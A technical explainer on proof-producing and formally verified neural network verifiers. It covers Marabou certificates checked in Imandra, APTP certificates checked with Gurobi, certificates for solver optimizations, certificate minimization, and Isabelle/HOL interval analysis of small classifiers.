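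if check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) = true, then no s satisfies As = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u and every constraint in C.

A change in how Marabou represents splits makes the proof easier. In the 2022 version, the active case adds the equation f = b, so the matrix grows as the checker moves down the tree. The newer version gives every ReLU a third variable, aux = f − b, which is never negative. Setting aux to 0 has the same effect as adding f = b, so a split now changes only bounds, and the equations stay the same throughout the tree.

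The proof has four main parts. The first uses the easy direction of Farkas' lemma to show that a leaf with a valid certificate has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues write every equation as a polynomial that equals 0 and every bound as a polynomial that is at least 0, so that x ≤ 3 becomes 3 − x ≥ 0. Some earlier proofs of Farkas' lemma in other proof assistants relied heavily on large matrix libraries, and the polynomial version was easier for Imandra to automate.

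The second part connects the polynomials back to the matrix and bounds that Marabou uses. The two forms obviously match on paper, but proving this in Imandra "was not trivial". Imandra needed little guidance for the equations. The bounds were harder because the program builds each bound's polynomial from the bound's position in the list, while the function that tests whether a vector is within its bounds works through the list one element at a time. The proof had to show that the two methods agree.

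The third part shows that a split loses no solutions. A split changes only bounds, so it is enough to show that any solution of the original case stays within the new bounds on one side or the other. For the inactive side of a ReLU split, the proof checks b, then f, then the remaining variables, whose bounds haven't changed. Desmartin and colleagues also cover splits on a single variable, where one case has x ≤ k and the other x ≥ k.

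The last part extends the result from leaves to whole trees by induction. If every solution of the parent would satisfy one of the two cases of a split, and neither case has a solution, then the parent has no solution. Imandra derived the form of this induction from the code of check_tree. The developers still had to supply lemmas for details that a paper proof would skip, such as that all the lists still have matching lengths after each split.

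### What the theorem leaves out

The most important gap is the ReLU lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues implemented Marabou's rules for these lemmas in Imandra but didn't prove them sound, so the theorem doesn't cover certificates that use them. In the published code, check_tree receives the lemmas stored at each node but doesn't use them. A leaf that needed one to reach a contradiction would therefore fail the check, which is safe but makes the certificate useless. Desmartin and colleagues call these lemmas "key to scaling to larger verification queries". In their paper on Picid, Isac and colleagues also say that the Imandra checker lacks support for basic optimizations, which restricts it to small networks.

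The theorem also starts from the query at the root of the tree, not from the network. Another program has to translate the network and property into A, u, l and C, and an error there could leave the property unproved even though the certificate is valid. For example, the root query includes bounds on the hidden neurons, which come from propagating the input bounds through the network.

The network from the previous section computes y = |x| for x between −1 and 1, so the property y ≤ 0.5 is false. Suppose a bug in the translation gave both hidden neurons an upper bound of 0.4 instead of 1. After a split at x = 0, in each case one hidden neuron is 0 and the other is at most 0.4, so y can't reach 0.5. Both leaves would have valid certificates, and the checker would accept the tree. The theorem would still be true, because the root query has no solution, but the query wouldn't describe the network.

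In their conference talk on the checker, Desmartin and colleagues list closing this gap between network and query as the first item of future work. They plan to do it with a proved-correct compiler that starts from Vehicle, a language for writing properties of neural networks. The theorem also doesn't cover the code that reads Marabou's certificate file, since it applies only to data that Imandra has already loaded.

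### What the extra certainty cost

Desmartin and colleagues ran the final evaluation on two sets of small networks, one for predicting collisions between two vehicles and one for steering a robot. They chose these networks because they offer many UNSAT queries that Marabou can solve quickly. They switched off the ReLU lemmas and left out the 50 of Marabou's 506 certificates that were 5 MB or larger.

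| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average C++ checking time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average Imandra checking time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Imandra took 4.56 times as long to check the certificates for the collision queries as Marabou took to solve them, and 4.76 times as long for the robot queries. Getting an answer and having Imandra check it therefore takes nearly six times as long as getting the answer alone. Imandra was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the collision queries and about 900 times slower on the robot queries.

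Desmartin and colleagues blame this slowdown mainly on exact arithmetic and the use of lists, so some of it has little to do with the proof. Exact fractions tend to get longer as the checker adds them up, while a double-precision number always takes 64 bits. The lists are wasteful because the checker writes each bound as a polynomial with a coefficient for every variable, even though at most one coefficient is non-zero. A network with 137 ReLUs has at least 411 variables before any simplification. The researchers expect better data structures to speed up the checker considerably, but they would then have to prove those structures correct too.

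The figures may understate the overhead for harder problems. The averages leave out the largest certificates, and Marabou ran without the ReLU lemmas that normally help it on larger networks. The evaluation doesn't measure how much faster Marabou would have been with them. A user who wants the full guarantee gives up that speed and also spends time running the checker.

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, so exact arithmetic and a soundness proof changed no answers in this experiment. They did give users a reason to believe the answers that doesn't depend on reviewing C++ code or on assuming that rounding errors stay small.

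The proof effort was modest compared with the size of Marabou. The proof of Farkas' lemma, including its supporting lemmas, is nearly 200 lines long. The instructions for the main theorem are only about eight lines long, because Imandra finds most of the steps once the user has named the right lemmas. Most of the work went into proving those lemmas. The group had a working checker in 2023 but published the complete theorem only in 2025, and the ReLU rules had still not been proved.

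### Which Marabou features work with certificates

This table combines the limits of the 2022 version of Marabou with those of the Imandra checker. Features in the middle column can appear in certificates that the C++ checker accepts. The last column covers only what the soundness theorem guarantees.

| Feature | Recorded in certificates? | Covered by the Imandra theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex on the linear equations | Yes | Yes |
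| ReLU splits, however Marabou chooses them | Yes | Yes |
| Interval tightening on single equations | Yes, through the multipliers | Yes |
| Bounds learned from a ReLU | Yes, with a fixed list of rules | No, switched off for the evaluation |
| Other bound-tightening methods | No, switched off in 2022 | No |
| Preprocessing | No, runs before recording starts | No |
| Max pooling, sign and absolute value | No, but possible in principle | No |
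| Sigmoid and tanh | No | No |

Max pooling and similar functions consist of linear pieces, so a solver can split on them much as it splits on a ReLU. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so Marabou has to approximate them, and it doesn't produce proofs for the approximations.

Preprocessing is a special case because Marabou can leave it on. This step simplifies the query before the search begins and sometimes settles the query by itself. Marabou then returns UNSAT without a certificate, as happened with some queries in the 2025 evaluation. Picid has the same limitation.

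Picid can also divide a query among several processors and combine their proofs into one. It can identify which combination of ReLU cases caused a contradiction and avoid that combination in the rest of the search, producing a proof each time. It still handles only ReLU networks, and it can't directly process a property that contains "or", so Isac and colleagues had to split each property in a set of handwritten-digit queries into nine separate queries. They checked Picid's proofs with Carcara, which uses exact arithmetic but has not been proved correct.

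## Certificates for optimized branch-and-bound solvers

A certifying verifier can in principle use any optimization, because the check doesn't depend on the optimization being correct, but the certificate has to contain enough for the checker to confirm the result. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, report that some verifiers switch off the optimizations their proofs don't support, which slows them down. Marabou did this in its 2022 experiments.

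LeCates and Wu report in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the top two places in two recent competitions. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer obtained certificates from both tools in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) by recording very little of what the tools do.

### What the solver logs

NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether the neuron is on (z ≥ 0) or off (z < 0). It assigns these variables one at a time, as a SAT solver would. After each assignment, it uses linear relaxation and linear programming to test whether any input could produce the assigned states and violate the property. If the test rules this out, NeuralSAT discards that combination of assignments and learns from the conflict, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes.

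The certificate is a list of the closed cases. Duong and colleagues call it an activation pattern tree proof (APTP). Their example network has four hidden neurons, and the solver closes four cases:

- neuron 4 off
- neuron 4 on, neuron 2 off
- neurons 4 and 2 on, neuron 1 off
- neurons 4, 2 and 1 on

These cases cover every combination, even though neuron 3 never appears. The file also contains the input region and the negated property. It omits the weights, which the checker reads from the network file. It has no multipliers, so it contains no proof that any case is free of counterexamples.

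Such a log is easy to add because every branch-and-bound tool that splits neurons has a point in its code where it closes a case. Duong and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

### How the checker settles each case

The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the cases form a proper tree, with an "on" and an "off" branch at every split. It then writes each case as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output h, the program has a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

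h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ au, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h = 0 and z ≤ 0, and setting a = 1 forces h = z and z ≥ 0, so the encoding is exact. The logged case fixes a for the neurons it mentions. If Gurobi reports that the program has no solution, the case is settled. If it finds a solution, the checker returns "uncertified".

Most cases leave many neurons undecided (601 on average in the programs from NeuralSAT's certificates), so Gurobi has to do its own branch-and-bound search. The correctness argument in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* treats each case as a simple linear program, but that is true only if the case fixes every unstable neuron. The log works more like advice on how to divide up the problem. A certificate with no splits would be just as good logically, but Gurobi would then have to solve the whole query. The checker makes use of this by trying the parent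 after it settles a case, and skipping the sibling if Gurobi can settle the parent directly.

The format is compatible with so many optimizations because the checker solves each case again, regardless of how the solver closed it.

The drawback is a larger trusted base. APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with about 20,000 lines for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, but it relies on Gurobi for most of the mathematics, and Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic. Duong and colleagues assume that Gurobi is correct and suggest using several optimizers to guard against errors. That would be worthwhile because NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi as its linear programming solver, according to Ladner and colleagues, so a single Gurobi bug could cause errors in both the verifier and the checker. The checker also computes the bounds l and u itself, and a wrong bound could exclude a real counterexample.

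Duong and colleagues describe the checking algorithm as proved correct, but the proof is on paper. They also ran CrossHair, a tool that explores paths through a Python program, on a simplified checker of about 100 lines that had no optimizations and used a simple arithmetic test instead of Gurobi. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before it reached its time limit. This testing is useful, but it gives much weaker assurance than the Imandra proof for Marabou's checker.

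### Success rate and checking time

Duong and colleagues tested the system on 400 safe robustness queries over 16 image classifiers, with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. Each query had 1,000 seconds for solving, logging and checking together. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker finished 363 queries (91%), and Marabou with its own checker finished 70 (18%). This comparison mixes the speed of the verifiers with the speed of the checkers.

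A fairer comparison uses 54 queries that Marabou had solved. Duong and colleagues extracted APTP certificates for them and timed both checkers:

| Checking time | Marabou's checker | APTPchecker |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 s | 3 s |
| Mean | 204 s | 9 s |
| Maximum | 785 s | 38 s |

(Their slides label the means as medians and the medians as means. This must be a mistake, because the mean can't be 4 seconds if half the runs took at least 204.)

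On hard queries, solving the cases again in Gurobi was over 20 times faster than checking Marabou's multipliers. The two checkers don't provide the same assurance, though, because Marabou's only has to add up equations, while APTPchecker depends on a full optimizer. In their paper on Picid, Isac and colleagues object that some existing proofs omit so many details that they place a computational burden on the checker, and this criticism fits APTP well.

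Across two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the checker accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates. It failed when a tree had too many cases or a case was too hard for Gurobi. NeuralSAT produced a median of 36 cases per certificate and α,β-CROWN produced 180, but α,β-CROWN's cases were easier. Identifying neurons that are always on or always off let the checker finish 36% more queries, and adding the parent test raised the gain to 46%.

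Duong and colleagues call the overhead of logging "minimal" but don't report it separately. It is probably small, since the solver only records decisions it has already made.

### Steering and inference

A certificate that records the reasons for a result, like Marabou's, has to account for each optimization separately. Many optimizations need no justification because they only steer the search, and a bad choice there can waste time but can't make a false statement look true. Examples are the rule for choosing the next neuron to split, the order in which the solver visits cases, and attempts to find a counterexample first. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that NeuralSAT added parallel beam search and restarts that year, both of which also only steer the search.

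The same upgrade added neuron stability, which relies on inference. If the solver infers that a neuron is always on, it skips the "off" case, so a wrong inference could make it miss a counterexample. Restarts can also involve inferences indirectly, because any clauses the solver keeps after a restart need a justification.

For linear inferences, two papers from December 2025 give exact checking rules. Suppose the known facts are Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables. Gokavarapu accepts a new inequality cᵀv ≤ τ if the certificate supplies multipliers λ with

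λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = cᵀ, λᵀb ≤ τ.

The known rows add up to the new inequality or a stronger one. A Farkas certificate is the case where c is 0 and λᵀb is negative. All the numbers are fractions, so the checker never rounds. The companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), adds rules for splits, learned clauses and combining results from several branches. Neither paper includes experiments, though the first has worked examples and the second only outlines a way to test the method on competition benchmarks.

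### Tuned slopes and split constraints

These rules already cover tuned slopes. The lower line for a ReLU, h ≥ αz, is α times the row h ≥ z plus (1 − α) times the row h ≥ 0. Both multipliers are non-negative exactly when α is between 0 and 1. When α-CROWN tunes its slopes by gradient ascent, it is in effect searching for good multipliers, and only the final values have to go in the certificate.

LeCates and Wu's tool Luna, a C++ implementation of α-CROWN, keeps separate slopes for lower and upper output bounds, so a certificate for both would need both sets of slopes. The certificate would also need to justify the bounds l and u that define each upper line. Isac and colleagues say in their paper on proof minimization that Marabou's proofs don't yet support linear relaxations of this kind. TorchLean can replay some bound certificates in Lean.

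α,β-CROWN gives each split constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, a non-negative multiplier β and tunes it along with the slopes. This β can serve directly as a Farkas multiplier. Marabou already records both the splits and the multipliers applied to them.

### Cutting planes

Certifying a cutting plane takes more than one sum of rows, because any inequality that follows from the existing rows already holds throughout the relaxed region and so removes none of it. A useful cut has to rely on the fact that each ReLU is either on or off.

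The network that computes |x| provides an example. It has h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The linear relaxation allows x = 0, h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0, which the real network can't produce. The cut

h₁ − h₂ ≤ x

removes this point, since 0.5 is greater than 0. No sum of the relaxation's rows can prove the cut, because the point satisfies all of those rows.

Two sums can prove the cut, one for each case of the first neuron. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x, and adding −h₂ ≤ 0 gives the cut. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and adding −h₂ ≤ x also gives it. The certificate for a cut is therefore a small proof tree whose leaves each prove the same inequality. Gokavarapu's companion paper handles this kind of step with a "merge" rule that turns certified bounds on the branches into a fact about the parent.

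No solver appears to emit such certificates for its cuts yet. APTP avoids the problem by leaving cuts out. If NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN closed a case using a cut, Gurobi would have to settle that case without it or find a similar cut itself.

### Learned clauses

A learned clause records a combination of neuron states that can't lead to a counterexample. Suppose a solver has fixed 20 neurons when it reaches a contradiction, but the rows with non-zero multipliers depend on only two of those decisions, neuron 4 on and neuron 2 off. Then no counterexample can have this pair of states, whatever the states of the other 18 neurons. The solver adds the clause "neuron 4 is off or neuron 2 is on" and never explores the combination again.

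Gokavarapu's certificate for a clause consists of the set of decisions and a list of Farkas multipliers. The checker adds the rows that those decisions imply and confirms the contradiction. If the solver left out a decision it had used, the corresponding row would be missing and the sum would not produce a contradiction.

Picid implements this idea. When its Marabou component finds a contradiction, Picid checks which bounds the multipliers use. It traces any bound that came from a ReLU lemma back through that lemma's proof, until only the original input constraints and the solver's decisions remain. Those decisions form the clause. Earlier tools found short clauses by repeatedly calling a linear programming solver, whereas Picid extracts them from a proof it already has. The final certificate combines these proofs with one from CaDiCaL, the SAT solver that manages the search, showing that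 the clauses rule out every combination of decisions.

NeuralSAT has used clause learning since its first version, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). The published APTP algorithm has no separate entry for learned clauses, but a solver could log each case that a clause rules out as another leaf for Gurobi to check.

### Network abstraction

Some verifiers replace the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the smaller network satisfies a safety property, so does the original. Elboher and colleagues propose a certificate that combines a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property with a proof that its possible outputs include all those of the original.

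They use CORA, a verification toolbox that merges neurons with similar bounds. CORA deletes the merged neurons and adds a range to the next layer's bias to cover their possible contributions. In one example, it merges three neurons with values in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution lies between −0.55 and −0.45, so the output neuron gets a bias in that range. Marabou can represent this with two inequalities, or with an extra input variable restricted to the range.

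A program can check the merge by recomputing the range from the weights and bounds, without having to decide which neurons to merge. A checker that followed the paper's own rule would reject the bias range of −0.05 to 0.45 that the paper gives when it encodes the example for Marabou. With that range, the smaller network would output at least 0.65 for an input on which the original outputs 0.2, so it wouldn't cover the original.

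To save computation, the proposed procedure first runs any fast verifier on the smaller network and produces proofs only if the answer is UNSAT. If the smaller network produces a spurious counterexample, or either proof fails, the procedure makes the smaller network more precise and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller certificates because the network has fewer neurons, but they call the paper a work in progress and report no implementation or measurements.

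### Input splitting and GPU arithmetic

Input splitting is easy to certify, and the Imandra checker already accepts it. APTP, however, defines its trees in terms of neurons. Duong and colleagues left ACAS Xu, the field's best-known control benchmark, out of their evaluation because its networks have so few inputs that verifiers don't need to split neurons.

Running many cases at once on a graphics processor needs no justification, because it only changes when the solver handles each case. The difficulty is rounding, and LeCates and Wu say that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to floating-point error.

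A certificate can fix this if the checker recomputes the final sums exactly, which is possible because every floating-point number is a fraction. In double precision, for example, 0.1 is stored as 3602879701896397/36028797018963968. The larger problem is that Gokavarapu's rule requires λᵀA to equal cᵀ exactly, so that the variables cancel, and rounded multipliers rarely achieve this. The solver would have to use each variable's bound to account for its small leftover term, as Marabou's format does automatically.

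The table marks which optimizations have a certificate that gives reasons, and which ones APTPchecker can handle by solving the case again.

| Optimization | What the certificate must contain | Published certificate? | Handled by APTPchecker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of splits, restarts | Nothing | Not needed | Yes |
| Tuned slopes | Final slopes and proved bounds l and u | Rules on paper; not in Marabou | Yes |
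| Split constraints | Both cases, with multipliers | Yes, Marabou | Yes |
| Cutting planes | A proof of the cut in each case | Rules on paper | In principle |
| Learned clauses | The decisions used, with multipliers | Yes, Picid | In principle |
| Network abstraction | Proof that the smaller network covers the original | Rules on paper | Not tested |
| Input splitting | Two ranges that cover the original | Yes, Imandra checker | No |
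| Batched GPU arithmetic | Multipliers that pass an exact check | Rules on paper | Yes, but Gurobi also rounds |

### Making certificates smaller

Producing certificates that include reasons can exhaust memory. In Isac and colleagues' minimization experiments, the proof-producing version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 GB available. With 2 GB, it ran out on 272 of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers.

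Isac and colleagues shrink the proof by deleting lemmas it doesn't need. When Marabou closes a case, their program finds which lemmas the contradiction uses, then which lemmas those depend on, and so on. It can delete the rest once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where they apply.

A second step removes lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. In one example, the sum at a leaf must equal 0 but is at most −2, partly because a lemma gives b₃ ≤ 0. Without the lemma, the query still implies b₃ ≤ 1, so the sum is at most −1, which is still a contradiction. The program keeps removing lemmas as long as the upper bound on the sum stays below 0. This could make certificates more sensitive to rounding, because the gap between that bound and 0 also protects them against small errors in the multipliers.

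The version that Isac and colleagues recommend also considers how many other lemmas each deletion would make unnecessary. It gave these averages on three of the six benchmarks, where the size counts the lists of multipliers:

| | ACAS Xu | Digit classifier | Sentence classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size before | 302,021 | 49,202 | 55,067 |
| Size after | 53,145 | 11,550 | 10,063 |
| Checking time before | 66 s | 1,633 s | 5.9 s |
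| Checking time after | 8 s | 365 s | 1.0 s |
| Solving time before | 266 s | 1,278 s | 14.7 s |
| Solving time after | 288 s | 1,406 s | 15.9 s |

Before minimization, checking a digit-classifier certificate took longer than solving the query. Across all six benchmarks, minimization reduced certificate size by 37% to 82% and added at most about 20% to solving time. One benchmark used leaky ReLU and max pooling, which Marabou's proofs couldn't handle in 2022.

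For ACAS Xu, the first step alone prevented the most memory failures. It eliminated all 57 and raised the number of certified safe answers from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then ran out of time.

### Correct answers without a guarantee

A certifying verifier can give a correct answer without giving the user a guarantee, as Isac and colleagues found with Marabou in 2022. In the 2025 minimization experiments, one ACAS Xu query still failed its check or ran out of memory, and the researchers suspect numerical instability.

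Certificates can also be missing because Marabou settled the query during preprocessing or because the format doesn't support the network. APTPchecker, for instance, can't yet handle residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. Sometimes the certificate exists but takes too much computation to check, as with the 0.6% to 6.3% of APTP certificates that the checker couldn't confirm.

Unlike a verified verifier, a certifying verifier can leave the user with a rejected certificate. The cause may be a harmless rounding error or a real bug, and the user can't tell which from the rejection alone. The user can send the failed case to another solver, as Isac and colleagues did with cvc5, or run the query again with different settings. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest settings while a network is under development, then switching to settings that produce easier certificates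 once every property has passed.

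## Interval analysis of networks proved sound in Isabelle/HOL

Achim Brucker and Amy Stell of the University of Exeter have been building the theory for a verified verifier in Isabelle/HOL, starting from interval arithmetic.

*Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) presented a formal model of feedforward networks and a prototype that imported a digit classifier from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. *Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification* (Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell, 2024) added the interval theory. A doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems* (Stell, 2025), combined the network model and the interval theory into a method for verifying networks. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025), released in November, made the network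 models available through the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs.

Brucker and Stell are motivated by certification. At their highest levels, the railway software standard EN 50128 and the Common Criteria for security products require a formal specification of the system. Brucker and Stell point out that existing certification methods also rely on human-readable program code, which a trained network does not have.

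### Three models of a network

The archive entry defines a network in three ways. The first is a graph, as in most textbooks, where each neuron is a node with a bias and an activation function, and each connection is an edge with a weight. The other two follow TensorFlow and treat the network as a sequence of layers. One stores the weights in lists and the other in matrices.

The list model runs faster, so Brucker and Stell recommend it for checking a particular network. Its prediction function passes the input through the layers in order. If the sizes don't match, it returns None instead of a wrong answer. They prove that a well-formed network returns a result exactly when the input has the right length.

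The matrix model is better for proving general theorems. To carry results from one model to the other, Brucker and Stell prove that for a well-formed network N and an input v of the right length,

predict_list(N, v) = predict_matrix(M, v),

where M is N converted to matrices. A second theorem covers the opposite conversion. Each proof goes through the layers by induction, with one case for each of the four layer types (input, output, activation, and dense, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before). On paper, most mathematicians would treat the two models as the same thing. In Isabelle, the conversions and the proofs that they agree take up about 20 pages of the entry's 210.

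The link to the graph model is less direct. Brucker and Stell define functions that add a dense, activation or output layer to a graph, and prove that the new edges follow the connection pattern the layer type requires.

The models cover sigmoid and tanh, which Marabou's certificates don't support. But their only layers with weights are dense, so they don't cover convolutional networks, which most image classifiers use.

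### From two properties to a soundness theorem

The interval theory relies on the two properties introduced with the small |x| network, interval extension (exact results on single points) and inclusion isotonicity (shrinking the input box gives an output box inside the original one). Neither property alone guarantees sound bounds. Let F be the interval version of f(x) = |x|. If F returned only the value of f at the input's midpoint, it would be an interval extension but not inclusion isotonic, and on [−1, 1] it would return [0, 0] and miss every other value. If F always returned [0, 0], it would be inclusion isotonic, because shrinking the input could never enlarge the output, but it would be wrong at every point except 0.

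Together, the properties rule out both errors and guarantee that F(X) contains f(x) for every x in X.

IBP has both properties at every layer. At an affine layer, a single-point box has radius 0, so the output also has radius 0 and is exactly Wx + b. Shrinking the box can't widen the range of any term wᵢxᵢ, so it can't widen the range of the sum. ReLU maps a single point to a single point, and because it never decreases, moving the ends of the input interval inward can't move the ends of the output interval outward.

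The properties also hold when one layer feeds the next. Let F be the interval version of the first layer f, and G that of the second layer g. If X ⊆ Y, then F(X) ⊆ F(Y), so G(F(X)) ⊆ G(F(Y)). On a single point x, F returns [f(x), f(x)], and G maps this to [g(f(x)), g(f(x))]. Induction extends the argument to any number of layers.

The soundness theorem for IBP with splitting follows. Let F now be the interval version of the whole network N:

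if the boxes X₁, …, Xₙ cover the input region, and every point of each F(Xᵢ) meets the output condition, then N satisfies the property.

The proof never uses the values of the weights.

According to the thesis abstract, Stell proved interval extension, inclusion isotonicity and Lipschitz continuity for neural network computations. Only part of this is public in the archive. The interval entry contains the definitions and the theorem about covering an interval with pieces. The network entry's table of contents lists a section on Lipschitz continuity but none on the other two properties. The derivation here therefore follows the archive's definitions, and the claim that Isabelle has checked it for whole networks comes from the thesis.

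Interval extension is stricter than soundness requires. A floating-point program that rounded every lower bound down and every upper bound up would return an interval slightly wider than a point, even when the input was a single point. It would still be sound but would break the first property. A proof for such a program would need the weaker condition that F([x, x]) contains f(x).

### Why smaller boxes give tighter bounds

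Soundness guarantees that the bounds contain the true output but not that they are close to it. Brucker and colleagues prove, as their main result, that splitting brings the bounds as close as the user wants, provided the interval function is inclusion isotonic and Lipschitz continuous.

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. Similarly, an interval function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output interval is at most L times as wide as its input interval. IBP satisfies this condition on ReLU networks because an affine layer multiplies widths by the absolute values of its weights and ReLU never makes an interval wider.

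The convergence argument divides an input interval of width w into n equal pieces. Each piece has width w/n, so its output interval has width at most Lw/n. That output interval contains at least one true output, so each end is within Lw/n of that output. Doubling the number of pieces halves this bound on the error.

In the earlier example, two neurons both equal the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1. IBP bounds their difference y by −1 and 1, although y is always 0. If the input range is split into n equal pieces, each neuron's interval has width 1/n, so the bounds on y become −1/n and 1/n. Proving y ≤ 0.01 takes 100 pieces, and no finite number is enough to prove y ≤ 0. Splitting can eventually prove any bound that holds with a positive margin, but it may never prove one that is exactly tight.

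For ordinary functions on vectors, Brucker and Stell prove Lipschitz continuity layer by layer. ReLU, the identity function and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. A dense layer's constant is its activation's constant multiplied by a bound on the size of its weight matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The product of the layers' constants is a Lipschitz constant for the network. In the |x| network, each layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, while the smallest valid constant for |x| is 1.

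These proofs take up more than a quarter of the archive entry. Much of the work is defining vectors and matrices whose dimensions are part of their type, and proving that they obey the usual laws for norms. In the February 2026 version, the lemma for a sequence of layers requires every layer to have the same width, so a network with layers of 9, 3 and 4 neurons would first have to be padded with zeros.

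### The three methods in the thesis

Stell describes three ways to verify a network. One of them, closed-form verification, uses symbolic execution, which runs the network on variables instead of numbers and simplifies the result to a formula. For the |x| network, the formula is y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and checking two cases is enough to prove y ≤ 1. The formula is exact, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU, as in branch-and-bound.

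Interval analysis is Stell's scalable method. Like IBP, it needs no case distinctions but may give loose bounds.

Interval refinement divides the input region into smaller boxes. For Lipschitz continuous networks, the convergence theorem shows that this can make the bounds arbitrarily precise.

The closed-form method is more like a certifying verifier than a formally verified one. Isabelle's simplifier searches for a proof about one network, and a small kernel checks each step, much as a checker confirms a certificate. Interval analysis instead uses a soundness theorem already proved for all networks.

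### The example networks

The archive entry contains two complete examples, both very small.

| | Compass | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 × 3 picture | 2 × 2 grey picture |
| Task | choose one of four diagonal directions | find a horizontal line, a vertical line or neither |
| Neurons per layer | 9, 3, 4 | 4, 16, 3 |
| Weights and biases | 46 | 131 |
| Hidden activation | identity | binary step |

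Neither network uses ReLU. The compass network has no nonlinear activation, so it amounts to a single affine map. Brucker and Stell prove in Isabelle that it classifies four specific pictures correctly, one for each direction, which is equivalent to testing it on those four inputs.

The grid network gives a better picture of what closed-form verification can do. Its hidden neurons use a step function, which returns 0 for inputs up to 0 and 1 for anything above. Isabelle proves that on every list of four real numbers, the network depends only on the sum

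s = x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀.

If every pixel is 0 (white) or 1 (black), s is the number that the pixels spell in binary. Rewriting Brucker and Stell's formula in terms of s gives these outputs:

| Value of s | Output |
|---|---|
| above 2.5 and up to 3.5, or above 11.5 and up to 12.5 | (0, 1, 0), a line in one direction |
| above 4.5 and up to 5.5, or above 9.5 and up to 10.5 | (0, 0, 1), a line in the other direction |
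| anything else | (1, 0, 0), no line |

The network has learned to recognize the numbers 3, 12, 5 and 10, which correspond to the four possible lines. But if x₁ is 0.75 and the other pixels are white, s is 3, so the network wrongly reports a line in a picture with only one dark pixel.

Brucker and Stell prove four robustness properties for this network. One is that the network always reports the same line when x₃ and x₂ are at least 0.96 and the other two pixels are at most 0.04, because s then lies between 2.88 and 3.48. Allowing 0.05 instead of 0.04 would make the property false, because with x₃ = x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₀ = 0.05, s is 3.6 and the network answers "no line".

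Interval arithmetic on the formula proves the 0.04 version in one pass, because the interval for s crosses no threshold. It can't prove another of Brucker and Stell's theorems, which states that exactly one output is 1 and the others are 0. If a box crosses the threshold at 2.5, interval arithmetic bounds the first two outputs separately, each between 0 and 1, so it can't rule out that both are 1. Splitting into smaller boxes doesn't help, because some box always crosses the threshold. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because a step function jumps and so isn't Lipschitz continuous. The closed form, however, proves the property directly.

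The examples come with no running times, so they give no evidence of how the methods would perform on larger networks. Both examples are smaller than even the networks in the Imandra evaluation.

### A proof method that runs inside Isabelle

The published work is a library for use inside Isabelle, not a standalone program exported from it. The manual in the archive entry describes a command to import a network, a command to import test data, and two proof methods. To verify a property, the user imports a network, states the property as a lemma and uses Isabelle to prove it. The result is a theorem about that network, and checking it requires running Isabelle again.

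Users can trade some assurance for speed. During an import, Isabelle proves that the network is well formed, and a setting controls how. The "safe" mode avoids Isabelle's code generator. The "eval" mode translates the definitions into program code and runs it. Brucker and Stell say this is often much faster, but its safety depends on how the code generator is configured. A third mode accepts the statements without proof, and a fourth skips them. The example files switch to "eval" for every import.

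The thesis lists a second entry, *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks*, as "to be submitted", so the archive may eventually contain more of the verification method. The second entry had apparently not appeared by April 2026, when the existing network entry still referred readers to the thesis for the verification approach and further examples.

### Importing the weights

TensorFlow.js, the version of TensorFlow for web browsers, saves a network as a text file that describes the layers and a binary file that holds the weights and biases, with four bytes for each number. Brucker and Stell's import command reads both files and defines the network in Isabelle, turning each number into an exact fraction.

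The import code is an ordinary program written in the language ML, and it has not been proved to read the files correctly. The proofs that run during an import check the network's structure, such as whether the sizes of neighboring layers match, but not whether the weights have the right values. If the code read the bytes of a number in reverse order, for example, a bias of 0.007 could become −2,318.5, and Isabelle could then prove true theorems about a different network from the one in the file.

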